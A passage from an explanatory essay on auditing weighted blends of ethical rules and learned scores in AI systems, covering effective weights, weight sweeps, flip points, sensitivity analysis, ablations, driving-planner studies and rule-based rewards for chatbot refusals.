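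The correlation ratio counts everything that moves with a variable, which is reasonable for predicting a country's position in a ranking. It can mislead an auditor who wants to know which part of a formula produces the decisions, because a component with a weight of zero can have a high correlation ratio if it correlates with one that has a weight. This is a serious worry for moral blends, since a model trained on human judgements will often give low scores to the same things that the rules forbid, so the two components could well correlate. The effective weight of a component with zero weight is always zero, so effective weight is the better first measure in an audit, with the correlation ratio as a check for curved relationships.

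### Evidence from published indices

Nobody seems to have measured component shares across many blended moral objectives, so the best evidence on how far declared weights differ from measured importance comes from composite indices. Paruolo and colleagues examined six. For each, they divided every variable's weight and correlation ratio by those of the most heavily weighted variable, then recorded the largest difference between the two results for any variable, so 0 would mean a perfect match.

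| Index | Declared weights | Measured correlation ratios | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% for each of six indicators | Roughly equal; 14% to 19% each when rescaled to add up to 100% | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Survey of academics 40%, survey of employers 10% | 0.81 and 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per capita 33%, school enrolment 11% | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.63 |
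| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three dimensions at 33% each | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Five pillars at 20% each | Rule of law 0.76, the others 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable use of resources" and "Sustainable World" 29% each | 0.64 and 0.06 | 0.91 |

(These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its conclusion gives slightly different gaps for the 2010 Human Development Index and the Sustainable Society Index.)

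The gaps have different causes. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four variables correlate so strongly that each ranks countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some pillars correlate negatively, so "Sustainable World" has almost no influence on the total despite its large weight.

Part of the measured gap between weights and importance comes from the method. The correlation ratio rises with the square of the weight, so two uncorrelated variables with equal variances and weights of 2 to 1 have correlation ratios of 4 to 1, even if the index is working as intended. Paruolo and colleagues criticise the Times Higher Education ranking because the ratio of teachers to students, which has a weight of 20%, matters much less than it should. But its correlation ratio is 0.21, about a quarter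 of the 0.81 for the academic survey, which has a weight of 40%, and squaring alone would produce that difference. The gap in the Human Development Index is harder to explain this way, because its importances are more equal than its weights, and squaring would make them less equal.

Choosing better weights may not fix the problem. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each variable its declared importance, measured by the squared correlation, for five of the six indices. They left out the 2010 Human Development Index, which already matched well and multiplies its dimensions rather than adding them. Four of the five indices needed at least one negative weight. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which required raising "Sustainable World" to 41% and cutting "Sustainable use of resources" to 16%.

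Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, repeated the exercise with curves instead of straight lines on three other indices, and two of them needed negative weights. One was the Resource Governance Index, which scores 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. Its developers gave the component for reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three 0.2. To make reporting practices twice as important as the others, the weights would have to be 1.30 for that component and 0.12, 0.05 and −0.46 for the rest. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the best solution put nearly all the weight on reporting practices. The correlation ratio still gave the other three components 63% of the total importance, although their weights had almost no effect on the score.

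The same limit applies to a blend of two components. If the rule and the learned score correlate at 0.8, no choice of non-negative weights can make the correlation ratio of one less than 0.8², or 64%, of the other's. To make the rule a tenth as important as the learned score by this measure, a designer would have to give it a negative weight, which would reward violations. Effective weights avoid this problem with two components, because shifting the nominal weight from one to the other moves the share continuously from 0 to 100%.

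Becker and colleagues also separate a component's own contribution from the part due to its correlation with the other components. They predict the component from all the others and measure how much of the variation in S is explained by the part the prediction misses. They attribute the rest of the correlation ratio to correlation. In the ten cases, the rule's 15% splits into 52% of its own and −37% from correlation. Becker and colleagues treat a negative part as a sign that the variables don't belong in one index, but it is unsurprising in a moral blend, because designers add a rule for the cases in which they expect the learned score to favour the wrong option.

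### The share depends on the cases

The effective weights for parts of the ten-case table are very different from one another:

| Cases | Rule's share | Learned score's share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 31% | 69% |
| 1 to 5, where the rule favours neither option | 0% | 100% |
| 6 and 7, where both favour the same option | 64% | 36% |
| 8 to 10, the conflicts | −88% | 188% |

The rule has its largest share in cases 6 and 7, where the system would have made the same choice without it. A test set with many cases like these would make the rule look dominant.

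A tiny share can be just as misleading. Suppose the rule favours neither option in 999 decisions with learned gaps like those in cases 1 to 5, and one more decision is identical to case 8. The rule's share is below 0.1%, which an auditor might take as proof that the rule has no effect, yet it decided the outcome in the only conflict. A working rule against giving out weapon recipes would produce the same pattern if most users never asked for one.

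The share can also become very large without any change in the system's decisions. If the designer of that system raises the rule's weight from 0.5 to 50 to make it act as a ban, the system makes the same 1,000 choices, but the rule's share rises to about 96% because of one case. An auditor who left that case out of the sample would measure 0%. Shares are therefore most reliable when both components vary in most of the cases, but a rule about something serious rarely does.

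When the rule's share is low, it is best to find out why. The rule may rarely separate the options, its penalty may be small next to the typical learned gap, or it may keep losing conflicts. You can tell these causes apart from the log. In the ten cases, the rule separates the options half the time. Where it does, the raw difference is 1 and the average learned gap is 0.94, so the two scales are about the same size. The five cases where it doesn't are much of the reason its share is only 31%, and without them the share is 45%. The two conflicts the rule lost account for the rest of the shortfall.

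### When the components have no common scale

In many systems, the components' scores will be on different scales, and sometimes nobody can say what would count as a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studies this problem for whole moral theories. Its agent is meant to be unsure which theory is right, so each theory gets a credence, the degree of belief in it. The paper first considers multiplying each theory's score by its credence and adding the results, which gives a blended objective with the credences as nominal weights.

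Ecoffet and Lehman use the trolley problem as their test. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Their utilitarian theory subtracts a point for everyone harmed, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Their deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harm that the agent causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0. They then change the deontological score for diverting from −1 to −10. The theory's preference between the two options stays the same, so they argue that no fact settles which number is correct. But the choice of number affects what the agent does when the two theories' scores are added. With equal credence in each theory, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above 2 if the score is −1, but only when X is above 11 if it is −10.

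A share calculated on such decisions would show that the deontological theory had gained influence, and comparing the typical size of the two scores would identify the scale as the cause. Neither would show which scale was right. The same problem arises when a penalty of −1 is combined with a learned score, unless the designer deliberately chose the exchange rate between them.

As a remedy, Ecoffet and Lehman divide each theory's scores by their typical spread across the available options, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Rescaling rewards by their standard deviation during training is a similar method. In their small simulated worlds, the agent then made the same choices whichever number the deontological theory used. Applying their method to the ten cases multiplies the rule by 1.27 relative to the learned score. Each component then has a 50% share, but none of the ten decisions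 change, and the rule is still outweighed in cases 9 and 10. Equalising the shares may therefore change nothing that matters to users.

The method also has a flaw that applies to any audit based on variance. Ecoffet and Lehman add a third option, "doomsday", that scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Neither theory would ever choose it, but it spreads out the utilitarian scores far more than the deontological ones. The division therefore shrinks the utilitarian theory's influence on the other two options, and in many situations the agent switches from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. If we treat the problem as a single decision, with equal credences and X ranging from 1 to 10, the agent would divert when X is above about 6 without the doomsday option. With it, X would have to be above 32, so the agent would never divert.

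They also tried giving each theory a budget of votes. The doomsday option then did not affect the result, but in the one-off trolley problem the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were at risk. Their evidence comes from a single training run per variant in toy worlds, though the doomsday problem follows from the arithmetic alone.

When a decision has more than two options, a very bad option that the system would never pick can dominate the variation in scores and so largely determine each component's share. An auditor can avoid this by measuring the shares on the difference between the two highest-scoring options in each case, though this ignores the other options.

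### Fixing the shares in advance

A designer could also choose the shares first and derive the formula from them. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a method for any number of variables. The designer standardises the variables, then multiplies the desired weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair. This gives the coefficients of a weighted sum whose correlations with the variables are exactly proportional to the desired weights. To get squared correlations in given proportions, the designer uses the square roots of those proportions as the desired weights.

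They tested it on simulated data with five variables, two of which were supposed to have four times the squared correlation of the other three. An ordinary weighted sum achieved this only when the correlations between the variables were nearly equal. The new method achieved it every time, as the algebra guarantees. The formula has the same form as the solution Paruolo and colleagues found for their indices, so it can also produce negative coefficients. It equalises squared correlations, which don't add up to 1, rather than dividing the variance into parts.

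If two standardised components correlate at ρ, the rule's coefficient is proportional to W_R − ρ·W_M and the learned score's to W_M − ρ·W_R, where W_R and W_M are the wanted weights. If the designer wants the learned score's squared correlation with the blended score to be four times the rule's, W_R is 1 and W_M is 2. When the components correlate at 0.6, the rule's coefficient is then proportional to 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so the system would reward rule violations.

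Even when both coefficients are positive, the designer gives up a fixed exchange rate. Beauducel and Kock write that their method removes the influence of the data's properties. It does so for the contributions, but it makes the coefficients depend on the data. In the ten cases, the components correlate at −0.39, and a designer who wanted the rule to have four times the learned score's squared correlation would get an exchange rate of 1.7. If the next batch of cases had the same spreads but a correlation of +0.39, the same target would give a rate of 9.6. Whether the system broke the rule for one user would then depend on what the other users in the sample had asked for.

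## Varying the weights and watching which decisions change

The most direct way to find out what a weight does is to change it and see which decisions change. A weight sweep repeats the same decisions over a range of weights. With decision-time blending, the auditor only has to redo the arithmetic on the logged scores. (Training-time blending requires a new training run for each weight.) The procedure is:

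1. Hold the cases fixed. Use the same situations, options and component scores at every weight. If the system drafts its own options, as Sparrow does, reuse the logged drafts.
2. Choose the grid. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choices, so set w_M = 1 − w_R and vary w_R alone. An even grid is coarse near the top, because going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the exchange rate from 4 to 9, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it only from 1 to 1.5. For a rule that should act almost as a ban, it's better to space the exchange rates on a log scale.
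3. At each weight, record the choice in every case and the total of each component, before weighting, over the chosen options.
4. Find the flip points, the weights at which a choice changes, and compare them with the nominal weight.

With two options and two components, the flip points have an exact formula. In a conflict where the rule-breaking option leads by g on the learned score, the weighted penalty equals the weighted lead when w_R = (1 − w_R)·g, so the choice flips at w_R = g / (1 + g). Cases 8, 9 and 10 have leads of 0.6, 1.4 and 1.6, so they flip at 0.375, 0.583 and 0.615. The other seven cases don't flip at any weight between 0 and 1.

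| Rule's weight w_R | Conflicts the rule wins | Avoidable violations | Learned score given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | none | 3 | 0 |
| 0.375 to 0.583 | case 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.583 to 0.615 | cases 8 and 9 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Above 0.615 | all three | 0 | 3.6 |

(The last column compares the system with one that always picks the option with the higher learned score.)

The decisions don't change near equal weights. A designer who wants to give the rule 40% of the weight and a colleague who wants 55% would get the same ten decisions. But raising the rule's weight from 0.58 to 0.62 reverses two of them. The designer's earlier candidate claims also require different weights. "No gain below 1.5 justifies a violation" holds only if w_R is at least 0.6, and at 0.6 the system still violates the rule in case 10. "The rule wins at least 95% of conflicts" requires a w_R above 0.615 on these cases.

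The plateau is wide partly because there are only three conflicts. With thousands of them, the flip points would be close together and the rule's win rate would rise fairly smoothly with its weight. So if moderate weight changes alter no decisions in a small test set, that is weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

With more than two options, it helps to draw each option's score as a straight line from its learned score at w_R = 0 to its rule score at w_R = 1. The system picks the option whose line is highest. Each line can be highest over only one continuous range of weights, so if the choice goes from A to B and back to A as the weight rises, there is an error in the sweep.

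### A check on the sweep itself

There is a more general version of this check. If the system really picks the highest score every time, raising a component's weight can never lower the amount of that component it achieves. The proof takes two inequalities. Let λ be the exchange rate w_R / w_M, and suppose the system picks x at λ₁ and y at a higher rate λ₂. Since x is the best choice at λ₁ and y is the best at λ₂,

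λ₁·R(x) + M(x) ≥ λ₁·R(y) + M(y)

λ₂·R(y) + M(y) ≥ λ₂·R(x) + M(x)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the M terms gives (λ₂ − λ₁)·(R(y) − R(x)) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is greater than λ₁, R(y) is at least R(x). The first inequality then implies that M(y) is at most M(x), so the learned score stays the same or falls. Here x and y can be single options, whole lists of choices, or policies, which are plans for what to do in every situation. The table above is consistent with this, since violations fall and the learned score given up rises at every step.

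When a sweep breaks this pattern, the usual causes are options that differ between runs, component scores that vary from one call to the next, and a search that stops before finding the best option. The auditor can check for noise by running the same weight twice. If the results differ, the auditor needs to average over repeated runs before interpreting any flip. If they agree, the search is the more likely cause.

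With three or more components, raising one component's weight can lower the chosen option's score on that component, unless the other weights stay fixed or shrink in proportion. Suppose option x scores 1, 3 and 0 on three components and option y scores 0.5, 0 and 4. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, x wins by 1.5 to 1.35. If someone moves 0.1 from the second weight to the first, y wins by 1.4 to 1.3, and the chosen option's score on the first component falls from 1 to 0.5. The system is still working correctly. It switched to y because the second component, on which x scores higher, lost weight.

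### Computing the weight at which ethical behaviour wins

Flip points can also be computed for whole policies, which is how Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues got the thresholds of 5.2 and 7 in their garbage game. The method comes from an earlier paper on the same game, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar. The algorithm keeps the weight on the agent's own goal at 1 and searches for the smallest ethical weight at which the best policy is also the most ethical one.

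The method first computes every policy that is optimal at some weight. It then takes the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up, and solves for the weight at which the first overtakes the second. Only the runner-up needs to be compared, because the optimal policies appear in order of ethical value as the weight rises. The paper also proves that such a weight always exists if at least one available policy fully satisfies the ethical objective.

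| Best policy | Value for own goal | Ethical value, earlier paper | Optimal at | Ethical value, 2022 paper | Optimal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | up to 0.52 | −0.5 | up to 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 | 0.24 | above 7 |

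The two papers describe the same three behaviours, but the ethical values in the 2022 paper are one-tenth as large, so the weights at which the best policy changes are ten times as high. At an ethical weight of 1, the best policy in the earlier paper takes the garbage to the bin, while the best policy in the 2022 paper still ignores the other agent. In the 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute a weight of 7.1 but then describe training the agent at 0.71, which on that paper's scale would produce the worst of the three policies. The 0.71 is probably left over from the earlier scale, since the ethical value of 2.4 that they report after training also belongs to that scale.

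The earlier paper trained an agent only at 0.71. The agent learned to use the bin in under 1,500 episodes, so the threshold worked in this small game. Without runs at 0.6 or 0.4, the paper doesn't show whether learning also follows the computed flip points at those values. The ethical value includes the bonus for using the bin, so the threshold doesn't apply to the rule alone.

An independent use of the algorithm shows that the minimum ethical weight depends heavily on which cases are tested. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent delivers a package across a grid with bridges, where people can fall into the water and need rescuing. If the agent always starts in the same corner, the minimum is 0.53. If it can start anywhere, the minimum rises to 3.56, because in one state the agent is about to reach its goal and has to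 turn back to save someone. Sweeping the weights only from the usual corner would have given 0.53 and missed this state.

The study then trained an agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the computed minimum. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent pushed nobody off a bridge and carried out a rescue in all 874 where someone ended up in the water. These results are reassuring about the agent, but testing the threshold would require runs at weights well below it. The algorithm also assumes that each action has one certain outcome. Here it relied on a list of states estimated by random sampling, so it could have missed a state that needs a higher weight.

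### Compromises that no weight can reach

Some options are not chosen at any weight, even if they look reasonable. Suppose a chatbot can refuse a borderline request, answer it in full, or answer it in part, and that the rule component is graded here instead of being −1 or 0. Refusing scores (1, 0), meaning 1 on the rule component and 0 on the learned one. The full answer scores (0, 1) and the partial answer scores (0.45, 0.45).

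With a weight of w on the rule and 1 − w on the learned score, refusing totals w, answering in full totals 1 − w, and the partial answer totals 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the weighted sum never selects the partial answer, even though it is undominated, meaning that neither alternative beats it on both components. In a sweep, the chatbot switches directly from answering in full to refusing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it has no middle option. If the partial answer scored 0.55 on both components, it would win whenever w was between 0.45 and 0.55.

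*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) separates the Pareto front, which contains every undominated policy, from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for some set of weights. Sweeping the weights of a linear sum finds the hull. The survey adds that weighted sums can't always express what a user wants.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that linear weights can find all the Pareto-optimal policies if policies may choose at random, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. In the chatbot example, a policy that flips a coin between refusing and answering in full averages 0.5 on both components, which beats the partial answer. But half the people who make the borderline request then get a full answer. Whether the coin flip is an acceptable substitute for the partial answer depends on whether the designer cares about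 the average or about each case.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that averages are the wrong target because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. Their agents play a survival game in which killing harmless animals helps the agent but counts as a violation. One agent's objective credits game points only in episodes with at most one kill and subtracts a small penalty for each kill. That agent exceeded one kill in 0.4% of episodes and averaged 1.04 kills in its worst tenth of episodes. Among the agents from an ordinary weight sweep, the one with the closest game score exceeded one kill in 13.8% of episodes and averaged 2.20 kills in its worst tenth.

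That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the swept agent also killed at nearly twice the rate overall. A fairer comparison is with an agent whose penalty weight adjusted itself during training to hold the average at half a kill per episode. This agent matched the first agent's game score and overall kill rate. It exceeded one kill in 1.3% of episodes and averaged 1.14 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, so the first agent's advantage on this task is small. The advantage was much larger on a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. There the first agent went over the limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the self-adjusting agent, though one of the training runs on that task collapsed.

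A designer who wants a compromise that no linear weights can reach has to change the formula, and the new formula can fail too. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which linear weights can't find the desired policy. A threshold method, which first discards actions that do too badly on one objective and then optimises the other, also misses it and settles on a policy that the desired one dominates. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews formulas that put more emphasis on whichever objective is doing worst. These can reach such compromises in principle, but the paper documents how they fail in training, for instance because the learning signals are very noisy.

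### Varying several things at once

With two components and fixed scores, one sweep covers every possible weighting. Most real blends have more components, as well as modelling choices that aren't weights, like the scale of the learned score or the penalty for a minor violation. The common approach is a one-at-a-time sweep, which varies each factor while holding the rest at their nominal values. This is misleading when changes that don't alter a decision individually would alter it together.

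The ten cases show this. Suppose the designer thinks the rule's weight could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.55, and the next version of the learned model might stretch or shrink its scores by up to 25%. Varying the weight alone changes no decisions, because both ends of the range are on the plateau. Varying the scale alone, with equal weights, changes none either, because the lead in case 8 stays below 1 and the leads in cases 9 and 10 stay above it. A designer who varied only one at a time would conclude that the system is robust.

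Changing the weight and the score scale together can flip all three conflicts. With a rule weight of 0.55 and scores shrunk by 25%, the exchange rate is 1.22 and the leads in cases 9 and 10 are 1.05 and 1.2, so the rule wins both. With a weight of 0.4 and scores stretched by 25%, the exchange rate is 0.67 and the lead in case 8 is 0.75, so the rule loses the only conflict it used to win.

A global sensitivity analysis finds these combinations by varying all the factors together. The auditor sets a plausible range for each weight and modelling choice, draws many random combinations, reruns all the cases for each, and records how often each decision changes. If the two factors above are drawn evenly from their ranges, about 6% of combinations change at least one decision. The correlation ratio from the previous section can then measure how much of the variation each factor explains. In case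 9, the weight alone explains about 14% of the variation in whether the decision flips, and the scale alone explains another 14%. The remaining 72% comes from the two in combination, which a one-at-a-time sweep can't detect.

The problem grows with the number of factors, because one-at-a-time sweeps stay close to the nominal values. If ten factors each have a range, their possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube, and every point in a one-at-a-time sweep lies inside the sphere that just touches the cube's sides, which takes up about 0.25% of the cube's volume. A global analysis, which varies all the factors together, covers more of the cube, but its results depend on the ranges chosen and don't directly show which weight to adjust. I'd use one-at-a-time sweeps to find where decisions flip, and a global analysis before claiming that a result is robust.

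In practice, modelling choices can matter as much as weights. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares driving planners that count risk from the car's own perspective, from that of other road users, or from everyone's. In large-scale simulations, counting everyone's perspective significantly changed how risk was distributed and lowered the overall risk, which varying the weights in the planner's formula would not have revealed.

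### Two driving studies

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one of the best-known moral blends. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk to each road user on each path, as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adds up costs for three principles, each with its own weight:

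- The Bayes principle counts the average risk across road users.
- The equality principle counts the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin principle counts the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.

A fourth term discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. The terms for speed and comfort also enter the total.

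Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to clearly less risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar. Harm to other road users in the simulated accidents was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

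This is decent evidence that counting other people's risk protects them, but it provides little evidence about the weights because all the principles had equal weights in every run. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights open and say that society should settle it. They also left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

A quick calculation suggests that the principles have very unequal effects. Suppose only one of three road users, a cyclist, is at risk, with a 1% chance of a collision that would do harm of 0.5. The Bayes cost is 0.0017 and the equality cost is exactly twice that. If the exponent γ is 1, the maximin cost is 0.5, or 300 times the Bayes cost, and it stays at 0.5 if the chance of a collision drops to 0.1%. The maximin cost would match the Bayes cost if γ were about 9. The exponent therefore affects the maximin principle's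 priority more than any moderate change in the principle's weight does, so a sweep should vary both. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* reuses all three costs and the exponent, so the same applies there.

The planner also has a limit on acceptable risk that no weight can override. It considers a path above the limit only when no path below it is available, and then it drops speed and comfort from the total. If the limit rules out every dangerous path in a test scenario, varying the weights may not change the decision, and an auditor who didn't know about the limit could wrongly attribute the car's caution to the weights.

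Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) varied the weights in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. In their scenario, a car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. Each path gets a score from a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort. The total is the weighted sum of the three scores, multiplied by a "balance" factor that shrinks as the weights become more unequal.

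With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues then found the highest-scoring option for every combination of the three weights. Strong priority for the driver favours the small-gap overtake, priority for the cyclist favours the large-gap overtake, and priority for the policymaker favours staying behind. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, small changes in the weights change the choice. The paper doesn't give the weights at which this happens, so we can't compare them with a nominal setting.

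Giving the policymaker an equal say thus produced an illegal manoeuvre, largely because of how the scores are calculated. The compliance score declines gently with distance into the wrong lane and is averaged over the whole path. With the paper's constant of 0.2, a car a full lane width (3.5 metres) over the line still scores about half for that moment. If it spends a quarter of the path there, it keeps about 87% of the compliance score, and at a weight of one-third the offence lowers its total score by only 0.04. Staying behind the cyclist lowers both the driver's and the cyclist's scores, and they fall further the longer the car follows. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might treat compliance as all-or-nothing, but they tested one scenario and did not vary the scoring functions or their constants.

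The balance factor does less than the paper suggests. It depends only on the weights, so at any given setting it multiplies all four scores by the same number and can't change which path wins. The exception is when a stakeholder's weight is zero. The factor is then zero too, so every path ties at zero and an auditor can't see what the car would do if it ignored that stakeholder. Leaving the factor out of the sweep avoids this problem.

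As Suryana and colleagues describe their map, the medium-gap overtake has no region of its own, although they designed it to balance the driver and the cyclist. It may be worse than another path on every score, or it may be a compromise that no set of weights would select. The three stakeholders' separate scores for each path would show which is true.

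## Removing one component

At either end of a weight sweep, where w_R is 0 or 1, one component has no weight. An auditor can skip the rest of the sweep and compare the system's normal choices with its choices at those ends. Machine learning researchers call this test an ablation. The flip rate is the share of choices that change when the auditor removes a component.

With equal weights, the ten cases give these results:

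| Cases | Normal choice | Rule removed | Learned score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | higher learned score | no change | tie |
| 6 | A | A | A |
| 7 | B | B | B |
| 8 | B | **A** | B |
| 9 | A | A | **B** |
| 10 | B | B | **A** |

Removing the rule changes only case 8, so the rule's flip rate is 10%. Removing the learned score reverses cases 9 and 10 and leaves cases 1 to 5 tied, so its flip rate depends on how the code breaks ties. If the code always picks A in a tie, cases 2 and 4 change too and the rate is 40%. If it always picks B, cases 1, 3 and 5 change and the rate is 50%. It's better to report reversals and ties separately, because the learned score outweighed the rule in the reversed cases, while the rule didn't favor either option in the tied ones.

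A high-priority rule can have a low flip rate. With two options, removing a rule can only change the choice in a conflict that the rule wins, so its flip rate is the conflict rate times its win rate, here 30% times one-third. If only 2% of decisions are conflicts, a rule that wins all of them has a flip rate of 2%. The auditor should also calculate the flip rate over conflict cases alone, where it equals the win rate.

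Removing one component at a time can fail to show which one drives a decision when there are more than two options, because both removals can change the decision. For example, the chatbot's partial answer scores 0.55 on both components. Refusing scores 1 on the rule and 0 on the learned score, and answering in full scores the reverse. At equal weights, the chatbot gives the partial answer. Without the rule it answers in full, and without the learned score it refuses. Both components are therefore decisive, but neither prevails, because the chatbot's choice at equal weights is not the top option of either one.

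### Choices that survive either removal

Cases 6 and 7 are overdetermined, meaning each component alone would have led to the same choice. They add nothing to either flip rate, so an auditor who looked only at flips might conclude that neither component influenced these choices.

If removing a component flips a choice, the component was necessary for that choice. To find out whether a component was sufficient, the auditor has to let it decide alone. With two components, the same pair of runs answers both questions, since removing the rule leaves the learned score on its own. The auditor needs both runs, because removing only the rule would show that the choice in case 6 doesn't depend on it, but not that the rule alone would have produced the same choice.

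With three or more components, removing one at a time can miss the effect of components that overlap. Suppose the designer adds a classifier for dangerous content, which also takes 0.5 off option A in case 8, where A's weighted lead on the learned score is 0.3. Removing the rule alone no longer changes the decision, because the classifier's penalty still outweighs the lead. Removing the classifier alone doesn't change it either. Single removals would therefore give both safety components a flip rate of zero on this case, but deleting both as redundant would be a serious mistake, because the system would then pick A and break the rule.

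Testing every combination of five components, which is necessary for calculating Shapley values, takes 32 runs. Removing each component in turn and running each one alone takes 11 runs, including the normal run, and catches the most common kinds of overlap.

### Zero, average, shuffle or reverse

There are several ways to neutralise a component, and they answer different questions. Here is what each does to the ten cases:

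| Method | Question | Choices that change: rule | Choices that change: learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | What would the system do without it? | 1 | 2, plus 5 ties |
| Fix it at its average | What if it couldn't tell the options apart? | 1 | 2, plus 5 ties |
| Shuffle it across cases | Does it matter that the score belongs to this case? | 2.25 on average | 4.65 on average |
| Reverse its sign | What if it favoured the opposite option? | 3 | 7 |

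In a plain sum, replacing a component with zero or with its average leads to the same choice, because either one adds the same number to every option. The results can differ if the system has a cutoff. Suppose it weights both components at 0.5 and acts only when the best option scores at least 0.1, and one option in four breaks the rule, so the rule component averages −0.25. If the best option is harmless and has a learned score of 0.3, it totals 0.15 with the rule at zero, and the system acts. With the rule at its average, the option totals 0.025, and the system does nothing. The rule component also never takes its average value, since an option either breaks the rule or doesn't.

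In a formula that multiplies its components, setting one to 1, or any other positive constant, removes its effect on the ranking. Sparrow, for example, multiplies its preference score by a rule factor, so setting that factor to zero would make every draft reply tie at zero.

Shuffling gives each case the rule gap from a randomly drawn case, with A and B swapped half the time because the labels are arbitrary. This preserves the typical size of the penalties, but the rule's flip rate more than doubles, mostly because penalties now fall on options that broke no rule, such as a polite refusal. A real system would never apply those penalties, so this figure overstates the rule's influence. Shuffling makes more sense when a trained network takes the component as an input, because the network may never have been trained on a constant zero and its response to one could be arbitrary.

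Reversing the rule changes cases 6, 7 and 8. In cases 6 and 7, this shows that the rule is strong enough to overrule the learned score if the two disagreed, which zeroing doesn't show. But a reversed rule rewards violations, so the 30% doesn't measure the rule's normal influence. Reversal is most useful for checking that the code uses the rule. If reversal changes nothing even in cases where the rule separates the options by more than the learned score does, the code is probably ignoring the rule.

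For most blends, zero is the sensible default, and the other methods are diagnostics.

### Leaving the rest alone or training again

The tests so far remove a component and leave the rest of the system unchanged. A designer can also refit or retrain the rest after removing the component, which can give a different result.

Suppose the designer of the ten-case system deletes the rule and refits the learned model to new human judgements. The raters dislike the violation in case 8, so A's lead of 0.6 becomes a deficit of 0.2 and the system still picks B. The rule is decisive in case 8 when the rest of the system is unchanged, but it is dispensable after refitting because the learned score has the same effect. Someone investigating a particular decision needs the test without refitting, while someone deciding whether to keep the rule needs to refit the model.

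Removing a component only at the selection step can also have less effect than retraining without it. If Sparrow already drafts few rule-breaking replies, removing the rule from its final selection step changes little, but retraining it without the rule reward could bring violations back.

When the rewards are blended during training, an auditor cannot remove one from the finished model and has to either rescore a fixed set of outputs or retrain the model without that reward. OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards includes both methods.

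For the rescoring test, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each request: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one clearly unacceptable one. On requests the model should refuse, the learned helpfulness score alone did not separate ideal refusals from flawed ones or from replies with forbidden content. Adding the rule reward put them in the right order. How much the rule reward helped depended heavily on the language model that judged whether a reply followed the rules. With the largest judge, the combined reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for requests the model should refuse and 1.52% for harmless requests. With the smallest judge, those error rates rose to 5.18% and 32.67%. If the system can't apply a rule accurately, an ablation of that rule mostly measures the quality of the judge.

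A good ranking of fixed replies doesn't show what a model will learn from the reward, so Mu and colleagues also trained models under different rewards. These are their medium-sized models from 2024, so the percentages are history, but the set of comparisons is still instructive. (The first two columns again correct for the appendix's swapped headings.)

| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
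|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Same score, plus ideal example replies and safety-related requests | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| All of that, plus the rule reward | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
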